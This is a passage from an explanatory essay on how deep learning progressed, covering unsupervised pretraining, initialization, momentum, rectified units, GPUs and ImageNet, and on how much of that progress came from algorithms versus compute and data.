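Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, instead had the network learn good starting weights from the images, mostly without labels.

Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of visible units for the pixels and one layer of hidden units for features. Each unit is either on or off, and chance plays a part in which. If v_i is the state of pixel i and h_j the state of feature j, then

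P(h_j = 1) = σ(b_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij)

P(v_i = 1) = σ(a_i + Σ_j h_j w_ij),

where σ is the logistic function and a_i and b_j are biases. The same weights work in both directions, so the machine can find the features of an image and also draw an image from a set of features. It is "restricted" because units in the same layer have no connections, which allows the program to update a whole layer at once.

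Training should make the real images probable. The gradient for one weight is a difference between two averages:

∂ log P(v)/∂w_ij = ⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_model.

The first average is how often pixel i and feature j are on together when the program shows the machine real images. The second is how often they are on together when the machine runs freely. To measure the second average exactly, the program would have to update the two layers in turn until the machine settled, which can take very many steps for each change to the weights.

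Contrastive divergence, which Hinton published in 2002, runs the machine for only a step or so instead of waiting for it to settle. The program shows the machine an image, picks which features are on, draws a reconstruction from them, and picks the features again from the reconstruction. If a pixel and a feature are on together in 40 percent of the images but only 25 percent of the reconstructions, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight between them by 0.015. This only approximates the true gradient, but it worked well and was much faster.

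To stack the machines, the program trains the first one on the images and freezes its weights. It then trains a second machine on the activity of the first one's hidden units. Hinton and colleagues proved that each extra layer improves a lower bound on the probability the model gives to the data, provided every machine learns by the exact gradient. They acknowledge that this guarantee does not hold when the machines are trained with contrastive divergence.

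The last stage is fine-tuning, which adjusts all the layers together. Hinton and colleagues used a procedure that alternates between recognizing images and generating them. Bengio and colleagues added an output layer and ran ordinary backpropagation on labeled examples, which became the usual method.

### The MNIST results

Hinton's network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. Training the layers one at a time took a few hours per layer on a 3-gigahertz Xeon processor and gave an error rate of 2.49 percent. Fine-tuning lowered the error rate to 1.25 percent and brought the total training time to about a week.

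The best comparable support vector machine had an error of 1.4 percent, and the best ordinary networks about 1.5 percent. None of these methods used information about which pixels are neighbours. The deep network's lead over the support vector machine was 15 images out of 10,000. This lead is not secure, because the network's error varied between 1.12 and 1.31 percent when Hinton and colleagues trained it for six more weeks. Convolutional networks with distorted training images had already reached 0.4 percent. The result mattered mainly because a deep, fully connected network had at last done at least as well as the shallow methods.

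Bengio and colleagues tested which part of the procedure made it work. They compared several ways of setting the starting weights in networks with three hidden layers. One replaced the Boltzmann machines with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Another trained each layer in turn using the labels.

| Starting weights | Test error | Test error with only 20 units in the last hidden layer |
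|---|---|---|
| Stacked Boltzmann machines | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Stacked autoencoders | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| One layer at a time, with labels | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Random | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Random, one hidden layer | 1.9% | 5.0% |

Pretraining each layer as an autoencoder worked nearly as well as pretraining it as a Boltzmann machine, so the theory behind Boltzmann machines was not essential. Pretraining without labels helped more than pretraining with them, perhaps because a single layer trained on labels discards information that later layers could have used.

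The experiment also cast doubt on the idea that pretraining mainly helps gradient descent fit the data, because even the randomly started networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, as the first column shows. Bengio and colleagues suspected that a wide last layer was memorizing the images despite poor features below it, so they shrank that layer to 20 units. The training error of the randomly started deep network then rose from 0.004 to 0.59 percent, while that of the pretrained networks stayed at 0. They took this as confirmation, but 0.59 percent is still small, and the pretrained networks' advantage on new images was no larger than before. Pretraining therefore probably also led the network to features that worked better on unfamiliar digits.

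Pretraining was less useful when the inputs carried little information about the answer. On a set of cotton prices, it lowered the error in predicting the next month's return from 43.0 to 35.8 percent. Also using the labels to pretrain the first layer lowered the error to 31.4 percent.

### Deep networks without pretraining

Four years later, Glorot and Bengio studied how much better deep networks could train from random starting weights alone. They used MNIST, the CIFAR-10 photographs and tiny grey versions of ImageNet photographs. They also wrote a program that drew unlimited pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. Each picture contained one or two shapes, which could overlap, and the network had to name them, which gave nine possible answers. All the networks in the table had five hidden layers.

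| Units and starting weights | Drawn shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, old habit | 82.6% | 2.2% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, old habit | 27.2% | 1.8% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new rule | 15.6% | 1.6% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

The new rule cut errors on the drawn shapes by over two fifths, but on MNIST it prevented only 12 mistakes per 10,000 images. Someone who tested it only on digits might have thought the gain was due to chance. Networks using the softsign function, which flattens out more slowly than tanh, had an error rate of about 16 percent on the shapes with either set of starting weights, so the new rule was one of several ways to avoid saturation.

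In the same year, *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) attributed the difficulty of training deep networks to the shape of the error surface, which often resembles a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the solution. Gradient descent bounces between the sides if the learning rate is high, but if the rate is low, it moves along the floor so slowly that the network seems stuck in a local minimum.

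Newton's method deals with this by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature, so it takes long steps along the floor and short ones across it. The curvatures form a table called the Hessian, H, with one entry for every pair of weights. For a network of 840,000 weights, that is about 700 billion entries. Martens avoided building the table by using a procedure that needs only the product of H with a chosen direction d. Two gradients are enough to estimate this product:

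Hd ≈ (∇f(w + εd) − ∇f(w))/ε,

where ε is a small number. In practice Martens used an exact version of this calculation and replaced H with a more stable approximation.

Martens tested his method on three deep autoencoders that Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had pretrained in 2006. These networks have 7 to 11 hidden layers and reconstruct an image after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. On synthetic images of curves, Martens's method started from random weights and had a test error of 0.20, compared with 0.82 for pretraining followed by standard fine-tuning. On digits the two were almost equal, at 2.55 and 2.61, once Martens added a penalty on large weights to both. They were also close on faces, at 122 and 124, but Martens could not reproduce the pretrained network and took the second figure from the 2006 paper. Martens's method fitted the training images better than pretraining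 did in every case where both figures exist.

Martens also started each unit with only 15 non-zero incoming weights, set at random, so that units differed from one another without saturating.

A simpler method turned out to be almost as good. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, used the same sparse starting weights with momentum, an addition to gradient descent that Boris Polyak had proposed in 1964. The program keeps a running velocity v and moves the weights by that amount:

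new v = μv − η∇f(w), and new w = w + new v.

If μ is 0.99 and the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to 100 times as long as they would be without momentum. Gradients that keep changing sign cancel out. Momentum therefore gives long steps along the valley floor without computing curvature. A variant by Yurii Nesterov measures the gradient slightly ahead, at w + μv, which corrects bad steps sooner.

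| Method | Curves | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no momentum | 0.48 | 2.1 | 36.4 |
| Gradient descent, best momentum | 0.074 | 0.73 | 7.7 |
| Hessian-free, improved version | 0.058 | 0.69 | 7.5 |

These are errors on the training images, so they show how well each method fits the data and say nothing about new images.

Momentum worked only with good starting weights. Doubling the initial weights raised the error on the curves from 0.074 to 0.083, but halving them raised it to 16, which means the network learned nothing useful. Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights, including those in Hinton and Salakhutdinov's 2006 paper, had probably failed because of poor starting weights. If so, part of pretraining's apparent advantage came from comparing it with poorly initialized networks.

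Suitable starting weights and strong momentum also helped recurrent networks. With both, a network of 100 ordinary tanh units and no LSTM-style memory cells learned a task from 1997, adding two marked numbers, in a version that spanned 80 time steps.

### Rectified units

A rectified unit has a slope of 1 whenever it is active, so it cannot saturate at high values and an error signal passes through it without shrinking. When the unit is inactive, its slope is 0 and no error signal passes through.

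Kevin Jarrett and colleagues at New York University tried several kinds of rectification in convolutional networks in 2009 and found that it improved recognition. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, arrived at rectification differently. They imagined replacing a logistic unit with infinitely many copies that share its weights but have steadily lower biases, so that a stronger input switches on more copies. The copies' combined output is very close to log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of max(0, z). Unlike a single logistic unit, the copies together can represent how strong a feature is as well as whether it is present.

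They tested the units on pairs of photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, with 291,600 labelled examples. They used about a fifth of these to choose the network's size and decide when to stop training.

| Hidden layers | Pretrained | Rectified units | Logistic units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| One | Yes | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Two | No | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Two | Yes | 15.2% | 18.8% |

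Rectified units with random starting weights beat pretrained logistic units, so changing the unit helped more than pretraining did. Pretraining the rectified units lowered the error further. A convolutional network had an error of 7.2 percent on the same task, using sharper images, so building in knowledge about images made a bigger difference than either change.

*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al., 2011) reported that deep rectified networks reached their best performance without pretraining when they had plenty of labelled data. Pretraining could still help when most of the data had no labels.

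### Why vision and speech dropped pretraining

Pretraining had set the weights to values from which gradient descent could make progress, and it had let networks learn from unlabelled data when labels were scarce. Better initialization methods and rectified units removed most of the need for pretraining to set the weights, and large labelled datasets reduced the need to learn from unlabelled data.

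LeCun (2010) presented unsupervised methods for convolutional networks that could work with very few labelled examples. But even with few labels, the advantage proved small. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, written in 2011 and posted five years later, Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) trained convolutional networks on 30 photographs from each category of the Caltech-101 collection. The best pretrained network classified 70.6 percent of the test images correctly. A network trained in one stage, with a penalty that kept most of its outputs near zero, reached 69 percent with far less computation.

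Pretraining also gave convolutional networks a small gain on digit recognition. *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*, a lecture slide from Toronto, reports that Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues used it in 2006 to lower the error from 0.49 to 0.39 percent, using 600,000 distorted images. That was a record, but only slightly better than the result from Simard's 2003 network, which had no pretraining.

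Pretrained networks set records in speech recognition from 2009, and within three years the technique had spread to several large companies. But Sutskever and colleagues cite AlexNet and speech networks by Abdel-rahman Mohamed and colleagues as evidence that networks up to eight layers deep could be trained from well-chosen random weights with little difficulty. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in their 2015 review that pretraining had proved necessary only for small datasets.

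Glorot and Bengio, however, cited earlier experiments in which pretraining still helped as the number of examples grew, and they claimed only that good starting weights closed much of the gap between networks trained with and without pretraining. Vision and speech groups dropped pretraining because the remaining benefit no longer justified an extra stage of training with its own settings to tune.

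By then, pretraining had changed what researchers believed about deep networks. Sutskever and colleagues trace the renewed attention to these networks to Hinton's 2006 paper, and researchers later studied starting weights partly to explain why pretraining helped. Learning from unlabelled data also returned on a much larger scale. Today's language models first learn to predict text without labels, but they train all their layers at once.

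### What a 1990s workstation could have shown

The original experiments needed far more computation than the early-1990s workstation assumed earlier could supply. The estimates below use the six-FLOP rule for backpropagation and about ten FLOP per weight per example for contrastive divergence. The estimate for Hinton's network also includes the repeated sampling in fine-tuning.

| One training run | Training compute | Time on the workstation |
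|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues, digits | 7 × 10^14 FLOP | 2 years |
| Sutskever and colleagues, curves | 8 × 10^14 FLOP | 2.4 years |
| Glorot and Bengio, drawn shapes | 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP | 5 years |
| Nair and Hinton, pretraining one layer | 6 × 10^15 FLOP | 18 years |

The experiments took even more compute. Sutskever and colleagues chose among six learning rates for each of nine momentum settings, which took 54 runs for the curves alone. Those runs would have taken the workstation about 130 years.

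Discovering the ideas would have taken much less computation. The variance rule can be derived with pencil and paper, and the measurements that support it do not require a trained network. Running 300 images forward and backward through Glorot and Bengio's largest network takes about 9 × 10^9 FLOP, or 15 minutes on the workstation. Researchers already had most of the rule. Schraudolph and Sejnowski noted in 1995 that others had been adjusting learning rates for fan-in since 1986, and *Efficient Backprop* grew out of a talk given in 1996.

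Showing that the rule mattered would have been harder. With 100 units per layer instead of 1,000, the drawn-shapes network has about 143,000 weights, and a full training run would have taken 50 days. A patient group could have compared two sets of starting weights, but not dozens. The group would have seen little difference on the digits that most groups used.

Discovering rectified linear units took even less computing. Fukushima's neocognitron used the same function in 1980, which is quicker to compute than a logistic curve. Researchers in the 1990s lacked a reason to compare the two functions in a deep network trained by backpropagation, and a labelled dataset hard enough to make the difference obvious.

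It is harder to say whether pretraining could have come earlier. Researchers had trained networks one layer at a time with labels by 1990, and Schmidhuber's sequence chunker of 1991 learned in stages without labels. Hinton's group did preliminary work on images of 16 by 16 pixels, using three fifths as many units per layer as in its final network. Pretraining a network of that size on the 7,291 zip-code digits from 1989 would have taken the workstation about a day and a half. The missing part was contrastive divergence, which Hinton did not publish until 2002. It reduces computation, so slow machines were a reason to look for it.

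Momentum was an old idea that many groups already used. Its value in deep networks became clear only in long runs that began from good starting weights and used momentum settings close to 1, which looked unhelpful at first. Of all these advances, this one depended most on having enough computing power to try many combinations.

Even with more computing power, researchers did not always use what they already knew. Chintala (2014) retrained AlexNet using the 1998 paper's rule for setting starting weights and matched the original's error in 50 passes through the data instead of about 90. This informal test suggests that the rule could still cut the training compute of the field's best-known network by nearly half.

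## How much of the later improvement came from algorithms, and how much from computers and data?

After 2010, methods, machines and datasets improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Two experiments on handwritten digits come close to changing one while keeping the others fixed. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, added later techniques to the small network that Bell Labs had trained on zip codes in 1989. In 2010 a group in Lugano ran the old training method on much faster hardware.

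### Later techniques on the 1989 network

Karpathy rebuilt the network with 9,760 weights, as in the original. The zip-code images appear to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used 7,291 of them for training and 2,007 for testing. He also had to guess some of the connections and how the weights were initialized. His copy misread 82 test digits, compared with 102 for the original, so the substitute digits may have been slightly easier.

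He then made a series of changes, keeping each one as he added the next.

| Change | Passes through the data | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| None (rebuilt 1989 network) | 23 | 82 |
| Softmax outputs, with a matching measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

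Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Karpathy switched off a quarter of the units in one layer. Rectified units made little difference when he tried them alone, so most of the last improvement probably came from dropout.

Together the changes removed about 60 percent of the mistakes. They also made training take nearly four times as long, so the original three-day run would have taken ten to twelve days. Recognizing a digit took no longer than before.

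The first two changes had effects small enough to be due to chance. They helped the network fit its training digits, soon perfectly, but it was already memorizing them. The later changes countered memorization. All the changes together removed 50 mistakes, and shifting the images removed 29 of those. Bell Labs was distorting training images by 1998, so more than half of the improvement came from a technique that researchers already had during the winter.

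Karpathy tested the effect of data separately. With 50,000 training images and the 1989 methods, the network misread 54 digits after 100 passes. With both the extra images and the later techniques, it misread 24.

The credit each factor gets depends on which one is added first. If the techniques are added first, they remove 50 of the 82 mistakes, and the extra data then remove another 8. If the data are added first, they remove 28 and the techniques then remove 30. On average the techniques remove 40 and the data 18, so the techniques get about 70 percent of the credit. This average over the possible orders is called a Shapley value. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used the same measure for later progress on photographs in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*.

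The amount of computing differed between these tests. The network processed about 30 times as many images in the run with extra data as in the original run, but less than four times as many in the run with new techniques. The new techniques gave a bigger improvement than the extra data did, with much less computing.

The gains from newer algorithms soon ran out. Karpathy tried a few other recent ideas without much success, including a tiny Transformer that did worse than the convolutional network. He concluded that further progress would need a larger network, and that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

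### Ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether MNIST required complicated methods. They trained five fully connected networks, with two to nine hidden layers and 1.34 to 12.11 million weights, without convolution, pretraining or momentum. Their GTX 280, a graphics card made for video games, ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor.

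The best network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights. It misread 0.35 percent of the test digits after 114.5 hours of training on a graphics processor. The same training would have taken about six months on the computer's main processor. More layers, more units and longer training halved the error of Simard's fully connected network of 2003.

The earlier record error rates were 0.39 and 0.40 percent, both from convolutional networks. A lead of four or five images in 10,000 is too small to show that the plain network was better, but it had at least matched them. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues then reached 0.31 percent by combining several such networks in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011).

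The group reports more than 10^15 weight updates per network, which is at least 6 × 10^15 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. That is over 2,000 times LeNet-5's training compute and would have taken about 19 years on the early-1990s workstation.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment only partly supports this, because it combined the older backpropagation algorithm with elastic distortions, a technique from 2003. The program distorted the digits anew at every pass, which the group credits with keeping a network of 12 million weights from memorizing 60,000 images.

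The starting weights were also better than they look. The group drew every weight between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of 0.00083. Multiplying this variance by the number of inputs to each layer of the best network gives factors between 0.4 and 2.1, and their product over the six layers of weights is close to 1. By the variance rule in the previous section, the signal would keep roughly the right strength through the network, whereas the older habit would have weakened it at every layer.

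Convolution still helped when the hardware was the same. In 2012 Cireşan and two of his co-authors lowered the error to 0.23 percent with a committee of convolutional networks trained on graphics cards.

### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

Karpathy changed mainly the methods, and the Lugano group mainly the hardware. A fuller test would run both old and new methods on both old and new machines. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for SAT solvers, programs that determine whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things.

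The team ran solvers from two periods on a Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

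On average, the old solvers solved 80 problems on the new machine and the new solvers solved 94 on the old machine, which gives the new algorithms a slight advantage. The advantage disappears if a problem counts as solved when any solver in the group solved it, since both combinations then solve 124 problems.

Old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 problems, and new solvers on the new machine solved an average of 191. New hardware alone added 27 problems and new algorithms alone added 41, but the two together added 138. About half of the total improvement appeared only when both had changed. Averaging over the two possible orders of change attributes 55 percent of the improvement to algorithms and 45 percent to hardware, but these shares don't show how much each depended on the other.

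Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers might give a different result. Developers also tune solvers to the machines of their day. The team suspects this is partly why MapleSat, the best solver on the new machine, was the weakest of the three modern solvers on the old one. A similar difficulty arises with neural networks, because researchers choose methods that suit their hardware.

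### How graphics processors became useful

A graphics processor contains many small units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication that can run in parallel this way.

In 2005 it was awkward to use a graphics card for anything but graphics. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard had to write each step of backpropagation as an instruction to colour the pixels of a shape. Their card trained a network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast as a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. But Intel's mathematics library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which cut the card's advantage to about 1.5 times. Another card trained faster but stored numbers with too little precision, and its networks made about twice as many errors.

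The team had considered other methods for the card, including support vector machines, decision trees and boosting, but ruled them out because those methods need to fetch data from memory too often. The methods that had displaced neural networks were harder to move to the hardware that was improving fastest.

Nvidia's CUDA, released in 2007, let programmers write for its graphics cards in a language similar to C. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used CUDA for the pretraining method that Hinton's group had introduced in 2006. For a single layer with 45 million weights, a GTX 280 processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor needed more than a day. They also cut the training time of a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The earlier networks they surveyed had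 between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

The speedup ranged from 12-fold to 72-fold and was greatest for the largest layers, so the small networks of the 1990s would have gained much less. When Karpathy tried the 1989 network on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, it trained more slowly than on his laptop, because a tiny network that learns from one image at a time leaves most of the chip idle.

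### Speech and translation

The effects of methods and data are easier to separate in speech recognition than in image recognition, because speech researchers used the same test for two decades. The test, TIMIT, is a collection of recorded English sentences from about 1990 in which programs have to identify the individual speech sounds. More training data cannot explain the fall in error rates on it. Robinson's recurrent networks, which ran on transputers, had an error rate of 26.1 percent by 1994. Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton lowered it to 23.0 percent in 2009 with a pretrained deep network, and Alex Graves, Mohamed and Hinton reached 17.7 percent in 2013 with three layers of LSTM cells.

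The 2013 work also shows how much design mattered among networks of similar size. Before a final refinement, the three-layer LSTM network had an error of 18.6 percent. A single LSTM layer with about the same number of weights had an error of 23.0 percent, and three layers of ordinary tanh units had an error of 37.6 percent. LSTM, invented in 1997, therefore halved the error at roughly the same network size.

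Faster machines mattered too. According to Understanding AI, Hinton's group trained its 2009 speech network using Nvidia's CUDA platform, and the results surprised him. He told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, and Nvidia later refused his request for a free one.

A better method could reduce the data needed to transcribe recorded telephone conversations. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft trained a deep network on 309 hours of speech. It got 18.5 percent of words wrong, compared with 27.4 percent for the standard method trained on the same recordings. The standard method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well.

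In 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google built a translation system that used one LSTM network to read a sentence and another to write its translation. The system had 384 million weights, about 36,000 times as many as the 1997 network that learned to bridge a 100-step gap. It trained for about ten days on eight graphics processors, using 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. The usual score for translation, BLEU, measures how many short runs of words match a human translation. Five of these systems together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a standard system built from tables of phrases.

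The cells and the training method were mostly old, so scale accounts for much of this result. But reversing the word order of the English sentence also helped, and it needed no extra computing. It raised a single system's score from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it put the first words of the two sentences close together. Without this change, the system might not have beaten its rival.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

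ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group began building at Princeton in 2007. According to Understanding AI, the group took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the web for pictures of each. Li had planned to hire students to check the labels, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They instead hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images. Neither web image search nor such a marketplace existed for most of the winter.

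Li's group released the collection in 2009 and started a yearly contest in 2010, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program made an error on a test image if none of its five guesses was right. Systems based on support vector machines won the first two contests, with little improvement from one year to the next.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that AlexNet won in 2012 with an error of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet. A single network, with an error of 18.2 percent, would still have won easily.

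The network had five convolutional layers, three fully connected ones and 60 million weights. It trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Most of its parts were old or adapted from earlier work.

| Part of AlexNet | Where it came from | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution trained by backpropagation | 1989 | Not tested separately |
| Momentum | 1964 | Not tested separately |
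| Shifted and mirrored training images | Distortions in use by 1998 | Prevented severe overfitting |
| Rectified units | 1980, revived in 2009–10 | Trained a smaller network 6 times faster |
| Averaging over overlapping patches, or taking their maximum | Variation on an old step | 0.3 points |
| Scaling each output by its neighbours' outputs | Similar to work of 2009 | 1.2 points |
| Random changes to brightness and colour | New | Over 1 point when only one guess counts |
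| Dropout | 2012 | Prevented severe overfitting but doubled training |
| Splitting the network between two cards | New for this design | 1.2 points, by allowing more filters |

Effects given in points are reductions in the five-guess error unless marked otherwise in the table. Overlapping patches, output scaling and the second card together account for 2.7 points, about a third of the single network's 8-point lead over the runner-up, though their effects may not add up exactly. Dropout could have reduced the error more than any of them, but Krizhevsky and colleagues do not give an error rate without it.

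Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, about 190,000 times LeNet-5's. The processor that trained LeNet-5 in 1998 would have needed nearly 1,300 years to train AlexNet. After adjusting for AlexNet's longer training time, its machine did about 85,000 times as much arithmetic per second as LeNet-5's. The rated speeds of the two sets of chips differ by a factor of only about 8,000, so software that used more of the chips' capacity presumably accounts for the remaining factor of ten. Krizhevsky wrote and published that software.

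AlexNet's rivals had the same photographs, so data alone cannot explain its lead. On the 2010 test images, AlexNet had an error rate of 17.0 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for that year's winning system and 25.7 percent for the best method published between then and AlexNet. But AlexNet also needed the photographs, since even with 1.2 million of them it overfitted badly without artificial variations and dropout.

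Progress on ImageNet after AlexNet is easier to divide between algorithms, computing and data. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to 124 systems, relating accuracy to computing, data and year of publication. They attribute 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network of 2015, to algorithms and 35 percent to computing. For the improvement from AlexNet to a very large Transformer of 2022, they attribute 42 percent to algorithms, 44 percent to computing and 15 percent to data. They estimate that algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months.

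### Hinton's four reasons

In lectures after AlexNet, Hinton gave four reasons why backpropagation had seemed to fail. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had chosen the starting weights badly, and they had used the wrong non-linear function.

The figure for computers is about right. In training, the 1989 Sun workstation performed about 250,000 floating-point operations per second and AlexNet's two graphics cards about 10^12, which is 4 million times as many. The figure for data depends on whether one counts images or pixel values. The ImageNet contest had about 165 times as many training images as the zip-code collection and about 100,000 times as many pixel values.

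AlexNet is weaker evidence for the importance of starting weights. Krizhevsky and his co-authors drew the weights in every layer with the same standard deviation, 0.01. For rectified units, the variance of the weights times the number of inputs should be 2, but in AlexNet this product was between about 0.04 and 0.9. Large pixel values and a constant added to the inputs of many units probably made up for some of the difference. Chintala's retraining suggests that better starting weights would have saved time but were not essential for this network. They mattered more in deep networks without convolution.

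AlexNet's non-linear function mattered mainly because it saved time. If the network had trained six times more slowly with tanh units, each run would have taken about a month. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

In a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, with a new prologue and epilogue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power. They call Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient. This is convincing for photographs, but networks also improved greatly on TIMIT and MNIST, two datasets that did not grow.

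### Computing, hardware luck and fashion

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Drawing on 70 years of AI research, he writes that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but simpler methods overtake these programs once computing becomes cheaper. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep networks later relied even less on such knowledge.

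The Lugano experiment fits this account, since a plain network with enough computing caught up with convolutional ones. AlexNet fits less neatly because, although it replaced hand-designed features, convolution and training on shifted images also build in human knowledge about pictures. Sutton accepts convolution and some similar assumptions as part of modern vision systems, so it is unclear how much built-in knowledge is too much. Algorithms still matter under his argument, because researchers had to find general methods that could make good use of cheaper computing. Kernel methods are general, but the computation they needed grew too quickly with the number of examples for them to do so.

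Sara Hooker puts more weight on luck in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Ordinary processors spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory, which slows the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. Special chips for neural networks existed by the early 1990s, but too few people bought them to pay for new versions. Video games then created a mass market for graphics chips, which happened to suit neural networks.

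*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues at Google, 2012) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 16,000 processor cores. A year later, as Hooker points out, another team did the same task with a handful of graphics processors.

Hardware slowed neural networks a great deal but did not rule them out, and Hooker sometimes overstates her case. She writes that training networks with many layers on ordinary processors was impossible, but Hinton's group did it in 2006. She also lists Morgan's Ring Array Processor among machines designed for logic programming, although Morgan's group built it for speech networks. She describes Lisp, the main language of AI at the time, as cumbersome for neural networks, but the Bell Labs group wrote its networks in a dialect of Lisp.

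Fashion also played a part. According to the 2017 prologue, a leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Li told an interviewer that before ImageNet, people "did not believe in data".

Fashion can directly explain at most perhaps three years of the delay before AlexNet in 2012, since a group with no prejudice against networks could have trained something like it once CUDA (2007) and ImageNet (2009) were available. Fashion may have had a larger indirect effect by reducing the number of people who might have collected photographs or written software for graphics cards sooner. In digit recognition, the data and the elastic distortions had been available since 2003. Cireşan and colleagues looked for earlier attempts to train very large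 plain networks on MNIST and found none. Their explanation was that deep networks had seemed no better than shallow ones, and that testing this properly on an ordinary processor could take months.

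## Do algorithmic gains grow with the scale at which they are used?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, a single rate for networks of every size. But when they measured separate levels of accuracy, the computing needed to label 60 percent of photographs correctly on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while the computing needed to reach 88 percent halved every three weeks. The second figure is probably unreliable, since few systems had reached that level, but it suggests that better algorithms might save more computing in large systems than in small ones.

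The gains from some methods clearly grow with scale. Backpropagation's advantage over changing one weight at a time grows with the number of weights, and LSTM's advantage grows with the number of time steps over which it must retain information. If most gains grow with scale, some of the progress since 2012 came from running a few ideas on bigger machines rather than from finding new ideas. Researchers with small machines would also have trouble telling which of their ideas were important.

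### Gains that depend on compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) of training compute C. If the old method reaches a given performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C).

For language models, they measure performance by the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 200. As compute grows, the loss of a well-tuned model usually falls along a curve called a power law:

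loss = E + A × C^(−a).

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose a new method follows the same kind of curve with its own constants B and b. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

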